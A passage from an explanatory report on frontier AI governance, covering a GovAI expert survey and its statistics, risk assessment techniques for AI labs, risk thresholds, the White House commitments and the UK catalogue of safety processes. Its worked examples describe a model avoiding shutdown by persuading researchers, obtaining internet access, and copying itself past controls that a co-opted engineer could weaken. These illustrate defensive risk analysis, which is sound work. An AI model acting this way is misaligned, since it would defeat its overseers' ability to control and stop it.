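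These comparisons are imperfect. Under the statements on updates and internal use, labs would treat either one much like an initial deployment, which involves more than repeating the assessment. Some people may have objected to that broader demand but still wanted the assessment. The statement on internal use was also optional. Support for it would have been 55% if all 15 people who skipped it had disagreed, and 84% if they had all agreed. The fall from 98.0% to 80.4% for updates is more secure because both figures cover all 51 respondents.

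The decline in support for outside scrutiny has less to do with how detailed the statements are. "AGI labs should commission third-party audits of their governance structures" is as vague as the statement on model audits, but it covers governance instead of models. Another statement makes rival labs the examiners. Schuett and colleagues suggested that governance audits scored lower because fewer people knew about them. Support for scrutiny by rival labs was 72% excluding "I don't know" answers, but an expert who supports "external scrutiny" may not support it from every kind of outsider.

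### Differences between lab staff and others

Lab staff had the most to lose from some of the practices, and on average they rated a few of these noticeably differently from other respondents.

| Practice | AGI labs | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause if sufficiently dangerous capabilities appear | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Register large training runs with a state actor | 0.87 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
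| Notify a state actor before deployment | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| Allow scrutiny by researchers from rival labs | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Lab staff were less supportive than academics of all three measures that would involve a government or halt development. They were more supportive than academics of letting rival labs examine their models, which is surprising if commercial secrecy was their main concern. On registering training runs, civil society was much closer to the labs than to academia, so the table does not show a simple split between labs and everyone else.

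Even on the statement about pausing, respondents differed mostly in how strongly they agreed. The published counts and averages imply that both people who disagreed worked at AGI labs, but at least 21 of the 25 lab respondents agreed.

Schuett and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between sectors for any single practice, but the groups were so small that this is weak evidence that the sectors agreed. The academic averages come from at most 11 people, so one person changing their answer from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" would shift the average by more than a third of a point.

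The standard error measures how far a group's average would typically stray by chance if one drew new groups of the same size from the same kind of people. For the statement on notifying a state actor, it was 0.25 for labs and 0.21 for academia, which gives about 0.33 for the gap between them. The observed gap of 0.90 is about 2.8 standard errors. Most researchers would have called this significant if it had been the only comparison, since the usual requirement is about two.

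But it was one of 50 comparisons, and that many at that standard should produce two or three false alarms. The researchers applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which makes the standard stricter as the number of tests grows. The strongest of the 50 results would need a gap of about 3.3 standard errors, or 1.1 points on this statement, so the test would usually miss a real difference of 0.90 between lab staff and academics. These figures are approximate because the researchers used chi-squared tests, which compare how answers are spread across the options, not their averages. These tests are also less reliable when only one or two people chose an option. Schuett and colleagues warned that significance tests on so few people can be "capricious".

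The differences in the table might also be due to chance. Across all 50 practices, the gap between lab staff and the 22 outsiders is wider than two standard errors for only three: pausing, notifying a state actor, and scrutiny by rival labs. Chance alone would produce about that many. The survey gives reasons to investigate whether lab staff are more reluctant to involve governments, but it cannot settle the question.

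### A discrepancy in the overall averages

Schuett and colleagues found no difference between groups on single practices, but they did find one across the whole list. Lab staff gave an average rating of 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia. Schuett and colleagues described the labs' lead over both groups as highly significant and took it to suggest that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more.

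The published averages for each practice do not support the labs' lead. Averaging all 50 gives 1.42 for labs, 1.45 for academia and 1.34 for civil society, which puts academics slightly ahead. Some statements had fewer answers than others, but weighting by the number of answers does not restore the labs' lead, because lab staff and the 22 outsiders then both average 1.44. The size of the groups cannot explain the figure for labs either, because the text and the sector table both give 25 lab respondents, although the text mentions 13 academics and the table only 11.

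The significance test has problems too. The researchers used the Mann-Whitney U test, which pairs every value in one group with every value in the other and counts how often the first group's value is higher, with ties counting as half. This count, U, cannot exceed the number of pairs. With 25 lab staff and 13 academics there are 325 pairs of people, but the paper reports a U of 325,295. The researchers must have compared individual ratings, treating each person's answers to up to 50 statements as if they came from different people.

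Counting each rating as a separate observation makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. Someone who readily chooses "strongly agree" for one statement is likely to do so for the next, so 50 ratings from one academic tell us far less about academics than one rating from each of 50 academics would. A sounder test would average each person's ratings, then compare the averages of the 25 lab respondents with those of the 13 academics.

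The U reported for labs and civil society, 1,106,715, is too large even if the test compared individual ratings. Twenty-five people rating 50 statements produce at most 1,250 ratings, and 13 people produce at most 650. That makes at most 812,500 pairs, and U cannot exceed the number of pairs. Either the reported U or the description of the groups must be wrong.

Outsiders cannot trace the error because the researchers withheld respondents' sectors to protect their anonymity. Schuett and colleagues could resolve it by recalculating the averages from the original answers. Until they do, the published results are not good evidence that lab staff supported the practices more than academics did.

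## Risk assessment techniques proposed for AGI companies

Nearly every expert in the GovAI survey wanted AGI labs to assess risks before releasing a model, but the survey did not include a method for doing so. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), which appeared two months after the survey closed, reviews ten techniques from other industries and suggests how AGI companies could use them. Schuett was also the survey's first author. The paper concentrates on catastrophic risks, loosely defined as widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Koessler and Schuett expected risk managers in other industries to find the techniques obvious, but they wanted to make sure AI companies knew about them.

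Following international standards, they sorted the techniques by the three steps of a risk assessment: identification, analysis and evaluation.

### How they chose the techniques

Koessler and Schuett started from IEC 31010:2019, an international standard that lists common risk assessment techniques. They then looked at practice in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biolabs (laboratories that handle dangerous organisms), using guidelines, textbooks and advice from risk management experts. They collected more than 100 techniques, although the standard already contained most of the popular ones.

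Koessler and Schuett excluded techniques that deal only with risks to the business itself, or that neglect unlikely but extreme events. Value at risk, which estimates how much an investor could lose under normal market conditions, does both. They also excluded methods for making sure people perform routine tasks reliably, because they could think of no routine task at an AGI company that would cause a catastrophe if done wrong. They left out many methods for testing hardware reliability as well, including fault tree analysis, which traces a failure back through combinations of broken parts. They advised companies to reconsider these choices if employees began overseeing a dangerous AI system, or if AI became part of critical infrastructure.

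Of the remaining techniques, they preferred those that can handle interactions between events, combine the knowledge of different specialists and look ahead. They mostly chose qualitative methods, since it is hard to put a probability on a catastrophe that has never happened, but they thought companies should at least try to estimate numbers. Where several techniques were similar, they kept only one, so an excluded technique is not necessarily bad.

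| Technique | Step | What the company does | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario analysis | Identification | Develops possible futures and looks for risks in each | Recommended |
| Fishbone method | Identification | Works backwards from an unwanted event to its causes | Recommended |
| Risk typologies and taxonomies | Identification | Sorts risks into categories and looks for gaps | Strongly recommended |
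| Causal mapping | Analysis | Draws a map of how events influence each other | Recommended |
| Delphi technique | Analysis | Collects expert forecasts over several anonymous rounds | Strongly recommended |
| Cross-impact analysis | Analysis | Estimates how each event changes the likelihood of the others | Encouraged |
| Bow tie analysis | Analysis | Maps the safeguards before and after an unwanted event | Recommended |
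| System-theoretic process analysis | Analysis | Examines how a whole system of safeguards could fail | Encouraged |
| Checklists | Evaluation | Has employees answer set questions before certain decisions | Encouraged |
| Risk matrices | Evaluation | Ranks risks by likelihood and consequence | Strongly recommended |

The researchers based the strength of each recommendation on their judgment of how useful and costly the technique would be. They did not test any of the techniques at an AI company.

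### Finding risks

In a scenario analysis, a company picks a few driving forces and combines them. For example, governments might regulate AI strictly or lightly, and developers might or might not publish their most powerful models for anyone to download. These give four possible futures, and staff discuss which risks each would create or worsen. They can do the same for emergencies such as a leaked model. The main weakness is that there is little evidence such scenarios come true. Staff also have no guidance on which forces to choose, so the result depends on who takes part.

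The fishbone method works back from an unwanted event to its causes. The company writes the event at the head of a diagram shaped like a fish skeleton and draws categories of causes as the bones. Staff then keep asking "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful. In a textbook example from aviation, one cause of a tyre failure is mismatched tyres, and the tyres are mismatched because someone replaced an old one with a newer version. An AI company planning a capability evaluation could ask how the model might avoid being shut down. Under "researchers" it might write that the model persuades someone to leave it running, and under "process" that nobody is watching during a change of shift. The diagram can't show feedback loops, such as two companies each cutting corners because the other does, and if staff forget a category, they will miss the causes in it.

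Typologies and taxonomies both sort risks into categories, but typologies base the categories on concepts and taxonomies base them on data. Because there are no data on AI catastrophes, Koessler and Schuett suggested typologies for the catastrophes and taxonomies for their sources, about which more is known. A good classification can expose gaps. For example, researchers at Google DeepMind sorted published accident scenarios by why an AI system ends up pursuing the wrong goal and by how this leads to catastrophe, either through one power-seeking system or through several systems interacting. Two of the six combinations had no published scenario, so the researchers could look there for overlooked risks.

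Good risk typologies take a lot of work (a Google DeepMind taxonomy of risks from language models had 23 authors) and are rarely complete. Koessler and Schuett therefore wanted companies to maintain at least two complementary typologies of catastrophic risk and review them regularly, for example every three or six months.

### Analysing causes and likelihoods

Causal mapping can show causes influencing each other, which a fishbone diagram's straight lines cannot. A group lists events, draws arrows between those that influence each other, and looks for loops and for events that many arrows lead to or from. An AI company could map which dangerous capabilities make others more likely, and test for those first. But an ordinary causal map doesn't show how likely the events are.

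The Delphi technique received the strongest recommendation for estimating likelihoods. A company sends questions to a group of experts, who answer independently and explain their reasoning. It then shares the answers without names, the experts revise their estimates, and the process usually repeats for two to four rounds. Before training a model, a company could describe the planned data and computing power to the experts, tell them what similar models can do, and ask which dangerous capabilities are likely to emerge. OpenAI had already consulted professional forecasters before releasing GPT-4, and they predicted, among other things, that delaying the launch would reduce competitive pressure.

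Research cited by Koessler and Schuett found that Delphi forecasts over short periods are usually more accurate than an average of individual judgments or an unstructured discussion. They found only one study of the method's long-term accuracy, a 30-year exercise about the mental health profession in the United States. Participants correctly predicted whether 14 of 18 scenarios would occur. That is encouraging, but they could draw on the profession's long history, while an AI catastrophe would be unprecedented. The process can also take months, and outside experts may need confidential information that a company won't share.

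Cross-impact analysis requires more work from experts, who estimate the probability of each event on its own and then its probability if each of the other events occurs. With ten events, each expert has to give 100 estimates. Software checks whether the estimates are consistent and uses them to simulate many possible futures. A company could use the results to see how releasing a new model might affect rivals' releases and investment. Koessler and Schuett found no empirical studies of the technique's accuracy. They also warned that the simulations focus on likely outcomes and may neglect catastrophes. Including the technique seems inconsistent with their selection criteria, because they had excluded the same kind of simulation as a separate technique partly for neglecting unlikely events.

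System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the idea that a system can fail even if none of its parts breaks. Analysts map the people and components that control the system, what each can do, and how each learns what is happening. They then ask when an action, or a failure to act, would be dangerous. In an aircraft, the automatic brake might not work, and the crew might not brake by hand because they expect it to. At an AI company, a researcher might become convinced after many conversations that a model is conscious and secretly give it internet access, even though every technical barrier worked as designed. STPA's main drawback is its complexity, and experts still dispute how much it adds to older methods. Koessler and Schuett suggested starting with the simpler bow tie analysis and moving on to STPA for complex problems.

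### A bow tie for a model that copies itself

A bow tie diagram puts an unwanted event at the knot in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Preventive controls go between the causes and the event, and reactive controls go between the event and its consequences. One example in the review is a model that copies itself during or just after training, an ability ARC had tested GPT-4 for.

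| Part of the bow tie | In this example |
|---|---|
| Causes | The model has access to the training software or to additional hardware, or it persuades people to give it access |
| Preventive controls | Keeping the computers off outside networks; requiring several people to approve access |
| Event | The model copies itself |
| Reactive controls | Physical limits on access; automatic detection of copies; a plan for responding to incidents |
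| Consequences | Copies evade the off switch; staff cannot tell whether they have found every copy; nobody notices that anything happened |

Drawing the diagram forces staff to say what is supposed to stop each cause and what they would do if that failed. For example, requiring several people to approve access makes it harder for the model to escape by persuading one engineer, but it doesn't help if the model already has the access it needs because someone misconfigured the training software.

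A bow tie's main limitation is that it treats each path as a separate chain. Limits on access appear on both sides of this diagram, so a single mistake could weaken both sides. An engineer whom the model has won over might approve its access and later ignore the alert about a copy, but the diagram would still show two lines of defence. A detailed bow tie is also useful to an attacker, so companies need to protect it.

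### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

The last step is to compare each risk with what the company is willing and able to accept. Checklists help with decisions that come up often and could add up to a large risk, such as which research to publish. For example, an employee answers questions about how a paper might help someone misuse AI, and certain answers may mean that management has to approve publication. Checklists spread responsibility across the company, but people may tick the boxes without thinking, and a fixed list is likely to miss dangers its creators didn't foresee.

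Koessler and Schuett strongly recommended the risk matrix for ranking risks. This is a table with classes of likelihood along one side and classes of consequences along the other. Each cell has a priority, and a company can attach rules to it, for example that it must always treat risks in the highest-priority corner.

Suppose a company calls an event "remote" if its probability over the next year is between 0.1% and 1%, and "occasional" if it is between 1% and 10%. It calls a loss "major" if it is between $100 million and $1 billion. It estimates a 20% chance that its new model will try to copy itself within the year, and a 10% chance that the preventive controls would then fail, which makes a 2% chance of a successful copy. The company expects a 90% chance that its reactive controls would contain the copy, at a cost of $20 million, and a 10% chance that the copy would escape and cause $2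 billion in damage. The average loss from a successful copy is therefore $218 million, so the risk goes into the "occasional, major" cell.

Multiplying the probability by the average loss gives the expected loss for the year. The table compares it with two other risks the company might face.

| Risk | Probability within a year | Average loss if it happens | Cell | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
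| The model copies itself | 2% | $218 million | Occasional, major | $4.4 million |
| Criminals use the model in a large cyberattack | 9% | $900 million | Occasional, major | $81 million |
| Intruders steal the model | 0.9% | $900 million | Remote, major | $8.1 million |

The cyberattack is in the same cell as the copying event, but its expected loss is almost 19 times as large. Expected losses within this cell can range from $1 million to $100 million. The theft is in a less likely class and would normally get the same priority as the copying event or a lower one, although its expected loss is nearly twice as large.

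Risk analysts have long known about these problems with risk matrices. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that matrices can give identical ratings to very different risks, and that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeated an earlier example of a US military standard applied to two fuel leaks. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour and the other ten pounds once a week. The standard would rate the weekly leak as the higher risk because each spill is bigger, even though the hourly spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

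Catastrophic AI risks are particularly difficult to assess with risk matrices. Krisper pointed out that the highest consequence class usually has no upper limit, so it can group together risks that differ by orders of magnitude. Cox found that matrices can lead to decisions worse than random choice when more severe events tend to be less frequent. Koessler and Schuett selected their techniques with rare, extreme events in mind.

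Their list of the matrix's limitations does not mention how much risks in the same cell can differ. They did warn that ratings depend on how finely a company divides its risks. If the company listed the three causes in the bow tie as separate risks, each with a probability of about 0.7%, all three would drop into the "remote" class even though the model had not changed. They also acknowledged that comparing different kinds of catastrophe involves ethical judgments, such as how to weigh deaths against lasting environmental damage.

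Krisper recommended replacing risk matrices with fully quantitative methods, which use ranges and probability distributions. For AI, those ranges would often be very wide, but a matrix doesn't avoid the problem, since someone still has to estimate that an event's probability is between 1% and 10% before calling it "occasional". A company could present its results in a matrix but base its decisions on the estimates behind each cell. Where likelihood is too uncertain to estimate, Koessler and Schuett suggested rating vulnerability instead, meaning how well existing controls would prevent or limit the harm.

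### Where model evaluations and red teaming fit

The ten techniques include neither dangerous capability evaluations nor red teaming, although both were among the survey's five leading practices. Koessler and Schuett wanted to review general techniques from other industries, so they left out methods developed specifically for AI, such as capability evaluations, and methods from information security, such as red teaming. They called their ten techniques "by no means sufficient" and said companies should also evaluate models for dangerous capabilities and for tendencies to use them.

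The ten techniques also depend on tests of what a model can do. Experts can use a bow tie analysis or a Delphi exercise to assess how often a model would try to copy itself and whether the company's controls would stop it, but without test results they would be guessing at the model's capabilities.

In the copying example, suppose a test shows that the model is far more persuasive than expected, and the company raises its estimate of the chance that the preventive controls would fail from 10% to 30%. The probability of a successful copy rises from 2% to 6%, and the expected loss from $4.4 million to about $13 million. The risk stays in the same cell of the matrix, so a company that looked only at the cell would miss the increase.

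These techniques can also guide evaluations. Evaluators can use a causal map to decide which capabilities to test first, and red teamers can look for ways around the controls in a bow tie diagram. In STPA, evaluations during training act as sensors that the people in charge use to detect new capabilities in the model.

### When to assess risks, and what should follow

Koessler and Schuett advised companies to assess risks continuously, with general assessments at regular intervals and further ones before each important decision about a model. They recommended starting before training and assessing again before the final large training run, before fine-tuning and even before capability evaluations, since testing a dangerous model could itself go wrong.

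No event requires one particular technique. For new and complex problems, the researchers recommended using several techniques together and involving people with different backgrounds. They also wanted companies to hire or contract experienced risk analysts, because a badly done assessment can create a false sense of security.

According to the review, risk assessment is worthless if the results don't affect decisions, and carrying out an assessment may be easier and cheaper than acting on it. The review therefore recommends that companies set up "structures and processes" to make sure they act on the results. It describes some parts of such a system, such as decision rules attached to checklists and matrix cells, but doesn't say who should be able to stop a release or what should happen if managers overrule an assessment.

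It also leaves open how much risk is too much. Koessler and Schuett assumed in their review that a company had already decided this, and listed the question for further research. In the copying example, managers can't use an expected loss of $4.4 million to decide whether to go ahead until they have set a limit. In its catalogue that autumn, the UK government asked companies to define risk thresholds in advance.

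### Later attempts to put numbers on the limits

A year after the review, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) addressed the missing question and distinguished limits on risk from limits on capability. In the copying example, a capability threshold might be that the model can install itself on a new server without help. A risk threshold might be that the chance of a copy escaping must stay below 0.1% a year. The risk threshold is more principled because it concerns the harm itself, but it is harder to check reliably.

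Koessler and colleagues advised companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Companies did not seem to be using risk thresholds at the time. In US aviation, by contrast, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Aviation engineers can draw on long experience with aircraft and their parts, while AI companies have no comparable record of catastrophes.

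Experts have been less enthusiastic about numerical limits than about thresholds in general. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 experts for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), though not everyone answered every question. On whether thresholds should be quantitative, 32.2% of answers were neutral, a higher share than for any of the other 97 statements. Many respondents also saw the lack of reliable ways to estimate risk as a problem. On basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, private sector respondents averaged -0.08 on the same scale as the GovAI survey, while the others averaged 0.70. Companies may therefore be reluctant to follow the 2024 advice, although "private sector" here covers more than AI developers.

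Several research teams have since tried to improve the estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) set out six steps for estimating harm and applied them to cyberattacks that use AI. The researchers argued that predicting annual damage above $1 billion is more useful than predicting a "significant" rise in risk, because events can prove the first prediction wrong. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) included a Delphi study with human experts, as the 2023 review had recommended. The researchers also experimented with language models as simulated experts, because human panels are hard to scale up.

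Koessler and Schuett left out Bayesian networks because they resembled cross-impact analysis, but these have also reappeared in later work. A Bayesian network is a diagram of events in which the probability of each depends on the events that lead to it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes how to use one to turn verbal thresholds for cyber risk into measurable probabilities.

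Model evaluations supply some of the data for these risk models. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposed basing limits on misuse on expected harm, and linked benchmark scores to the probabilities and damages in its risk models. However, it found too little evidence to support a numerical limit for biological weapons, one of the risks that worry governments most.

Developers had changed less. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reported that companies still mostly used capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk, and that the use of established risk management methods for frontier AI remained "comparatively limited". Most organisations did not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, which is a task for risk identification techniques. Companies may do more internally than they publish.

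Ziosi and colleagues also described a growing reliance on marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to a baseline. Companies use different baselines, including their own previous model and competitors' models. If each release may be 10% riskier than the last, ten consecutive releases can all pass while the total risk grows to about 2.6 times its original level. An absolute limit, like those used in aviation, would catch this increase if the risk could be measured.

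Even detailed company policies may omit the estimates that such a limit depends on. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework a score of 9% for its method of modelling risk. The framework required a plausible route to severe harm before the company would track a risk, but no explicit estimate of the harm's probability or size. The paper also criticised the company for modelling risks only after deciding which ones to track.

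## The UK government's catalogue of frontier AI safety processes

The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* on 27 October 2023, five days before the Bletchley summit. It lists nine processes, divided into 42 groups of practices, for the few organisations that build the most capable models. Six of the nine came from promises that AI companies had made to the White House in July. The document also describes how a company could set limits on risk in advance, a question that Koessler and Schuett had left open.

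### The White House commitments

President Biden brought seven companies to the White House on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. His administration had consulted 20 other governments, including the UK's, about the companies' promises, according to the White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

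The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. In shortened form, the companies would:

1. subject models to internal and external red teaming;
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that anyone needs to run a copy of a model;
4. reward outsiders for finding and reporting flaws;
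5. develop watermarks or other ways to recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on their models' capabilities and limitations;
7. give priority to research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

For red teaming, the companies promised to develop a detailed testing regime "for all major public releases of new models within scope" and to draw on independent experts. They would pay significant attention to five topics: help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons; cyber capabilities; the effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems; self-replication; and societal risks such as bias. The text doesn't specify what access the experts would have, how long they would test, or what result would delay a release.

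It is also less explicit about timing than the fact sheet, in which the companies commit to testing before release. The red-teaming commitment doesn't specify when the tests happen. But the companies also promised to publish the results of tests for a model's "fitness for deployment", so testing before release is the natural reading.

Where a commitment mentions particular models, "within scope" covers only generative models that are more powerful overall than any already released. The text lists GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the released models. A company could therefore have released a new model as capable as GPT-4 without any duty to red-team it.

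On 12 September, eight more companies joined: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Some of them might never have built a model that the July text covered. The second version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), applies to any generative model more powerful than the company's own best one. That covers more models, but companies have to consider the five red-teaming topics only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and each company judges what is relevant. A company that makes image generators, for example, could reasonably leave out tests for self-replication.

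Neither version created a legal duty. The companies intended to keep their promises until regulations covered substantially the same issues, and the White House called the July commitments only a first step towards binding obligations.

### The request before Bletchley

The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) included among the event's objectives both cooperation between countries and what individual companies should do. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, opened formal talks with interested groups in early September. On 25 September, LBC's *Tech Secretary hoping for agreement over AI safety ‘smoke alarm’ at summit* (2023) reported that she hoped countries would agree on a "smoke alarm" for AI risks. She also expected "some agreement with companies" on responsible capability scaling, according to AJ Bell's *UK tech secretary aims for deal over AI safety ‘smoke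 alarm’*.

That month Donelan asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies, and the government gave them nine areas to cover. The replies appeared on 27 October, the same day as the catalogue. The government's press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, lists Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. A companion web page, also titled *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), adds Inflection. Counting Google DeepMind as Google, these are the same seven companies that made the July commitments.

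The government intended the catalogue partly as a guide to what a good policy might contain, for people reading the companies' policies. The companies saw the catalogue before publication. Nine organisations, including ARC and GovAI, and four University of Oxford academics commented on drafts, discussed research questions or suggested practices. Because GovAI contributed, a practice's appearance in both GovAI's survey and the catalogue is not fully independent evidence of support for it.

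### The nine processes

| Process | Examples of what a company would do | Among the July commitments? |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | Set limits on risk in advance and decide which safeguards each limit triggers | No |
| Model evaluations and red teaming | Test models for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders test them too | Yes |
| Model reporting and information sharing | Inform governments about a model before and during training and at release | Yes |
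| Security controls | Protect model weights and screen staff | Yes |
| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | Give outsiders a clear way to report flaws | Yes |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | Research watermarks and databases of generated content | Yes |
| Research on risks | Develop defensive tools and study effects on society | Yes |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Filter requests and answers; be able to withdraw a model quickly | No |
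| Data input controls and audits | Search training data for dangerous material and remove it where appropriate | No |

The catalogue reduces the eight July commitments to six headings by combining information sharing with public reporting and omitting the commitment to use AI to solve society's problems. The government added controls on misuse and data because it thought risk management would probably require more than the companies had promised.

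The catalogue also went well beyond the July text under some of the headings they shared. In July the companies had promised to set up or join a forum for sharing information about risks. In the catalogue, a company would describe a model to the government before training it, including the planned data and computing power, and explain why the training run did not pose an unacceptable risk. It could support this explanation with evidence from smaller models. During training, it could report test results at each checkpoint and say whether it had expected any dangerous capabilities that appeared.

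Many software companies pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who find security flaws. The July commitments extended this idea to AI, but the catalogue warns that it doesn't transfer easily. Once someone has found a way around a model's safeguards, it can be unclear how to fix the problem, so publishing the discovery may help attackers more than it helps the company. The catalogue also cautions that every known method of watermarking AI-generated content could be bypassed.

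### Responsible capability scaling

Under responsible capability scaling, a company decides in advance what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. It assesses a model's risks before developing it and again before deploying it. The early assessment is useful because a dangerous model can cause harm even if the company never releases it, for example if someone steals it. Assessments should try to cover all plausible and serious risks, including unlikely but severe ones, and should also consider the model's benefits. Evidence can come from tests, experience with earlier models, audits of training data and expert forecasts. If the company later fine-tunes the model or gives it new tools, it could repeat the assessment.

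The company also sets risk thresholds. The government's example is a company that wants to avoid deploying a system that "significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud". Two people could easily disagree about whether a model does this, so the company should translate the objective into observations specific enough that several observers with the same information could agree on whether the model has reached the threshold. The catalogue does not include an example of such a translation.

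Suppose a company has a set of 100 hacking exercises and decides that a model that can solve 50 of them needs better protection against theft and identity checks on its users. Anyone who sees the results can check whether a model has reached that limit. Koessler and colleagues would call the limit a capability threshold, but the catalogue uses "risk threshold" in one place for an unacceptable level of risk and in another for assessment results linked to dangerous capabilities.

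A model might also pass a threshold between two tests. The government therefore suggested setting thresholds conservatively and adding lower "buffer" thresholds that trigger action early. In the example, the company might set a buffer at 30 exercises. If the model solves 25 at one checkpoint and 42 at the next, the company pauses training and puts the safeguards in place while the model is still below the threshold of 50. Without a buffer, the company might continue training and find at the following checkpoint that the model can solve 60 before any safeguards are ready. A buffer only works if it is wide enough to cover the progress a model makes between tests. If the model had jumped from 25 to 60 between checkpoints, it would have passed both thresholds before the company could act.

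For each threshold, the company commits not to take certain further steps until specific safeguards are in place. It then assesses the remaining risk, because the planned safeguards may be too weak. The government suggested that companies could use criteria for accepting risk, as other industries do, such as reducing it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". It also wanted companies to inform the relevant authorities when a model reaches a threshold, and again before deployment, once the safeguards are in place.

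The necessary safeguards depend on what the company wants to do with the model. The catalogue lists five important stages: further training, small-scale deployment such as internal use, large-scale release, giving the model new abilities such as internet access, and irreversible deployment. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, because the company can't recall the copies and users may be able to remove the safeguards. The government recommended starting with small or reversible deployments so that a company can notice harm before it becomes too large to undo. But it noted that open models significantly benefit researchers, including those who work on safety, and that these benefits may sometimes outweigh the risks.

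If a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready, the company should be prepared to pause training or reduce access to the model. It might warn customers in advance that they could lose access and make plans to limit the disruption. "Prepare to pause" is weaker than "pause", because a company could write contingency plans without promising to pause. But the commitment to proceed only with safeguards in place would have much the same effect as that promise, if the company made it and kept it. The catalogue doesn't explain what a company should do if it pauses and its competitors carry on.

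Internal accountability and outside verification are meant to ensure that a company follows its own policy. The board might approve the policy, with named people responsible for key decisions and different people for different parts of risk management. The catalogue mentions independent audits as one form of outside verification. Companies could also publish their thresholds and consult the government and others about them, since the public bears many of the risks. But companies set the thresholds themselves, and the government did not propose a minimum standard.

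### What to test, and when

Model evaluations and red teaming provide much of the evidence for these decisions. In the catalogue, "evaluations" means repeatable tests that often produce numbers, as distinct from open-ended red teaming. The government wanted companies to test for four kinds of problem:

- **Dangerous capabilities**, such as writing code to exploit software flaws, deceiving people, or helping someone make a biological weapon.
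- **Lack of controllability**, meaning a tendency to use capabilities in ways that neither users nor developers want.
- **Harm to society**, such as discrimination when people use a model's output to make decisions.
- **Weak security** in the system itself.

The catalogue's example for controllability is self-replication, which it describes as capabilities that could let a model copy itself to other computers and run there. This confuses what a model can do with what it tends to do. ARC's tests of GPT-4, for instance, were not designed to find out whether the model would try to replicate when nobody wanted it to, which would require a different kind of test.

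Before training a new model, a company can test earlier or similar models of different sizes to see how dangerous capabilities grow with size, and use the results to predict what the new model will be able to do. During training and fine-tuning, it tests the model at checkpoints chosen in advance, looking for signs of undesirable properties and comparing the results with its predictions. These tests can help it decide whether to pause or change the training. If the model is much better at hacking than predicted, for example, the company has reason to doubt its other predictions too.

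The most extensive tests come after training and before release, and riskier deployments need more intensive testing. A novel model that millions of people will use would need more testing than a small update for a few customers. After release, the company tests the model at regular intervals, especially after major updates that may have made earlier results obsolete. It can then improve the safeguards, limit access or return to a previous version. Other organisations that deploy the model should also test it for their own use, and its developer should give them the information they need.

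### Access for outside evaluators

The government's guidance on outside testing was much more specific than the GovAI survey's one-sentence statement on audits. The government wanted companies to let independent evaluators test their models, especially before deployment, and described the access those evaluators would need.

| What evaluators would get | Why it matters | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
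| Sufficient time | Models may become riskier or harder to evaluate | No minimum; the time may need to increase |
| Ability to fine-tune the model | People could modify a widely distributed model in the same way | Secure access, possibly on infrastructure that the company provides |
| Versions without safeguards | Users may find ways around the safeguards, or remove them from a leaked model | Where possible |
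| Related models and internal measurements | Comparing models of different sizes helps predict future capabilities | None stated |
| All components of the deployed system | Flaws may lie in filters or plug-ins, not in the core model | Where possible, balanced against protecting the system's defences |
| Freedom to share and discuss results | Governments, users and other companies can make better decisions | Restrictions where necessary |

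Some of these items, such as fine-tuning and the freedom to share results, would have removed limits ARC faced when it tested GPT-4. An evaluator with all the access in the table could fine-tune a model to try to reveal hidden abilities, test it with and without its safeguards, and share the results.

Outside access creates risks, such as the theft of a model that evaluators have downloaded to their own computers. The government suggested that if security was inadequate, companies could let evaluators use a model only through an interface that prevents copying. Companies could also check evaluators' identities or watermark the copies they receive. For tests that involve national security, officials with security clearance might have to work in a secure environment.

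When sharing results, evaluators might have to withhold information that could cause substantial harm, is proprietary, or would distort competition. Detailed instructions for getting a model to help with a weapon are an example of the first kind. "Proprietary information" is a much broader category, and a company might apply the term to an embarrassing test result. The catalogue doesn't specify who would settle a dispute over what counts as proprietary.

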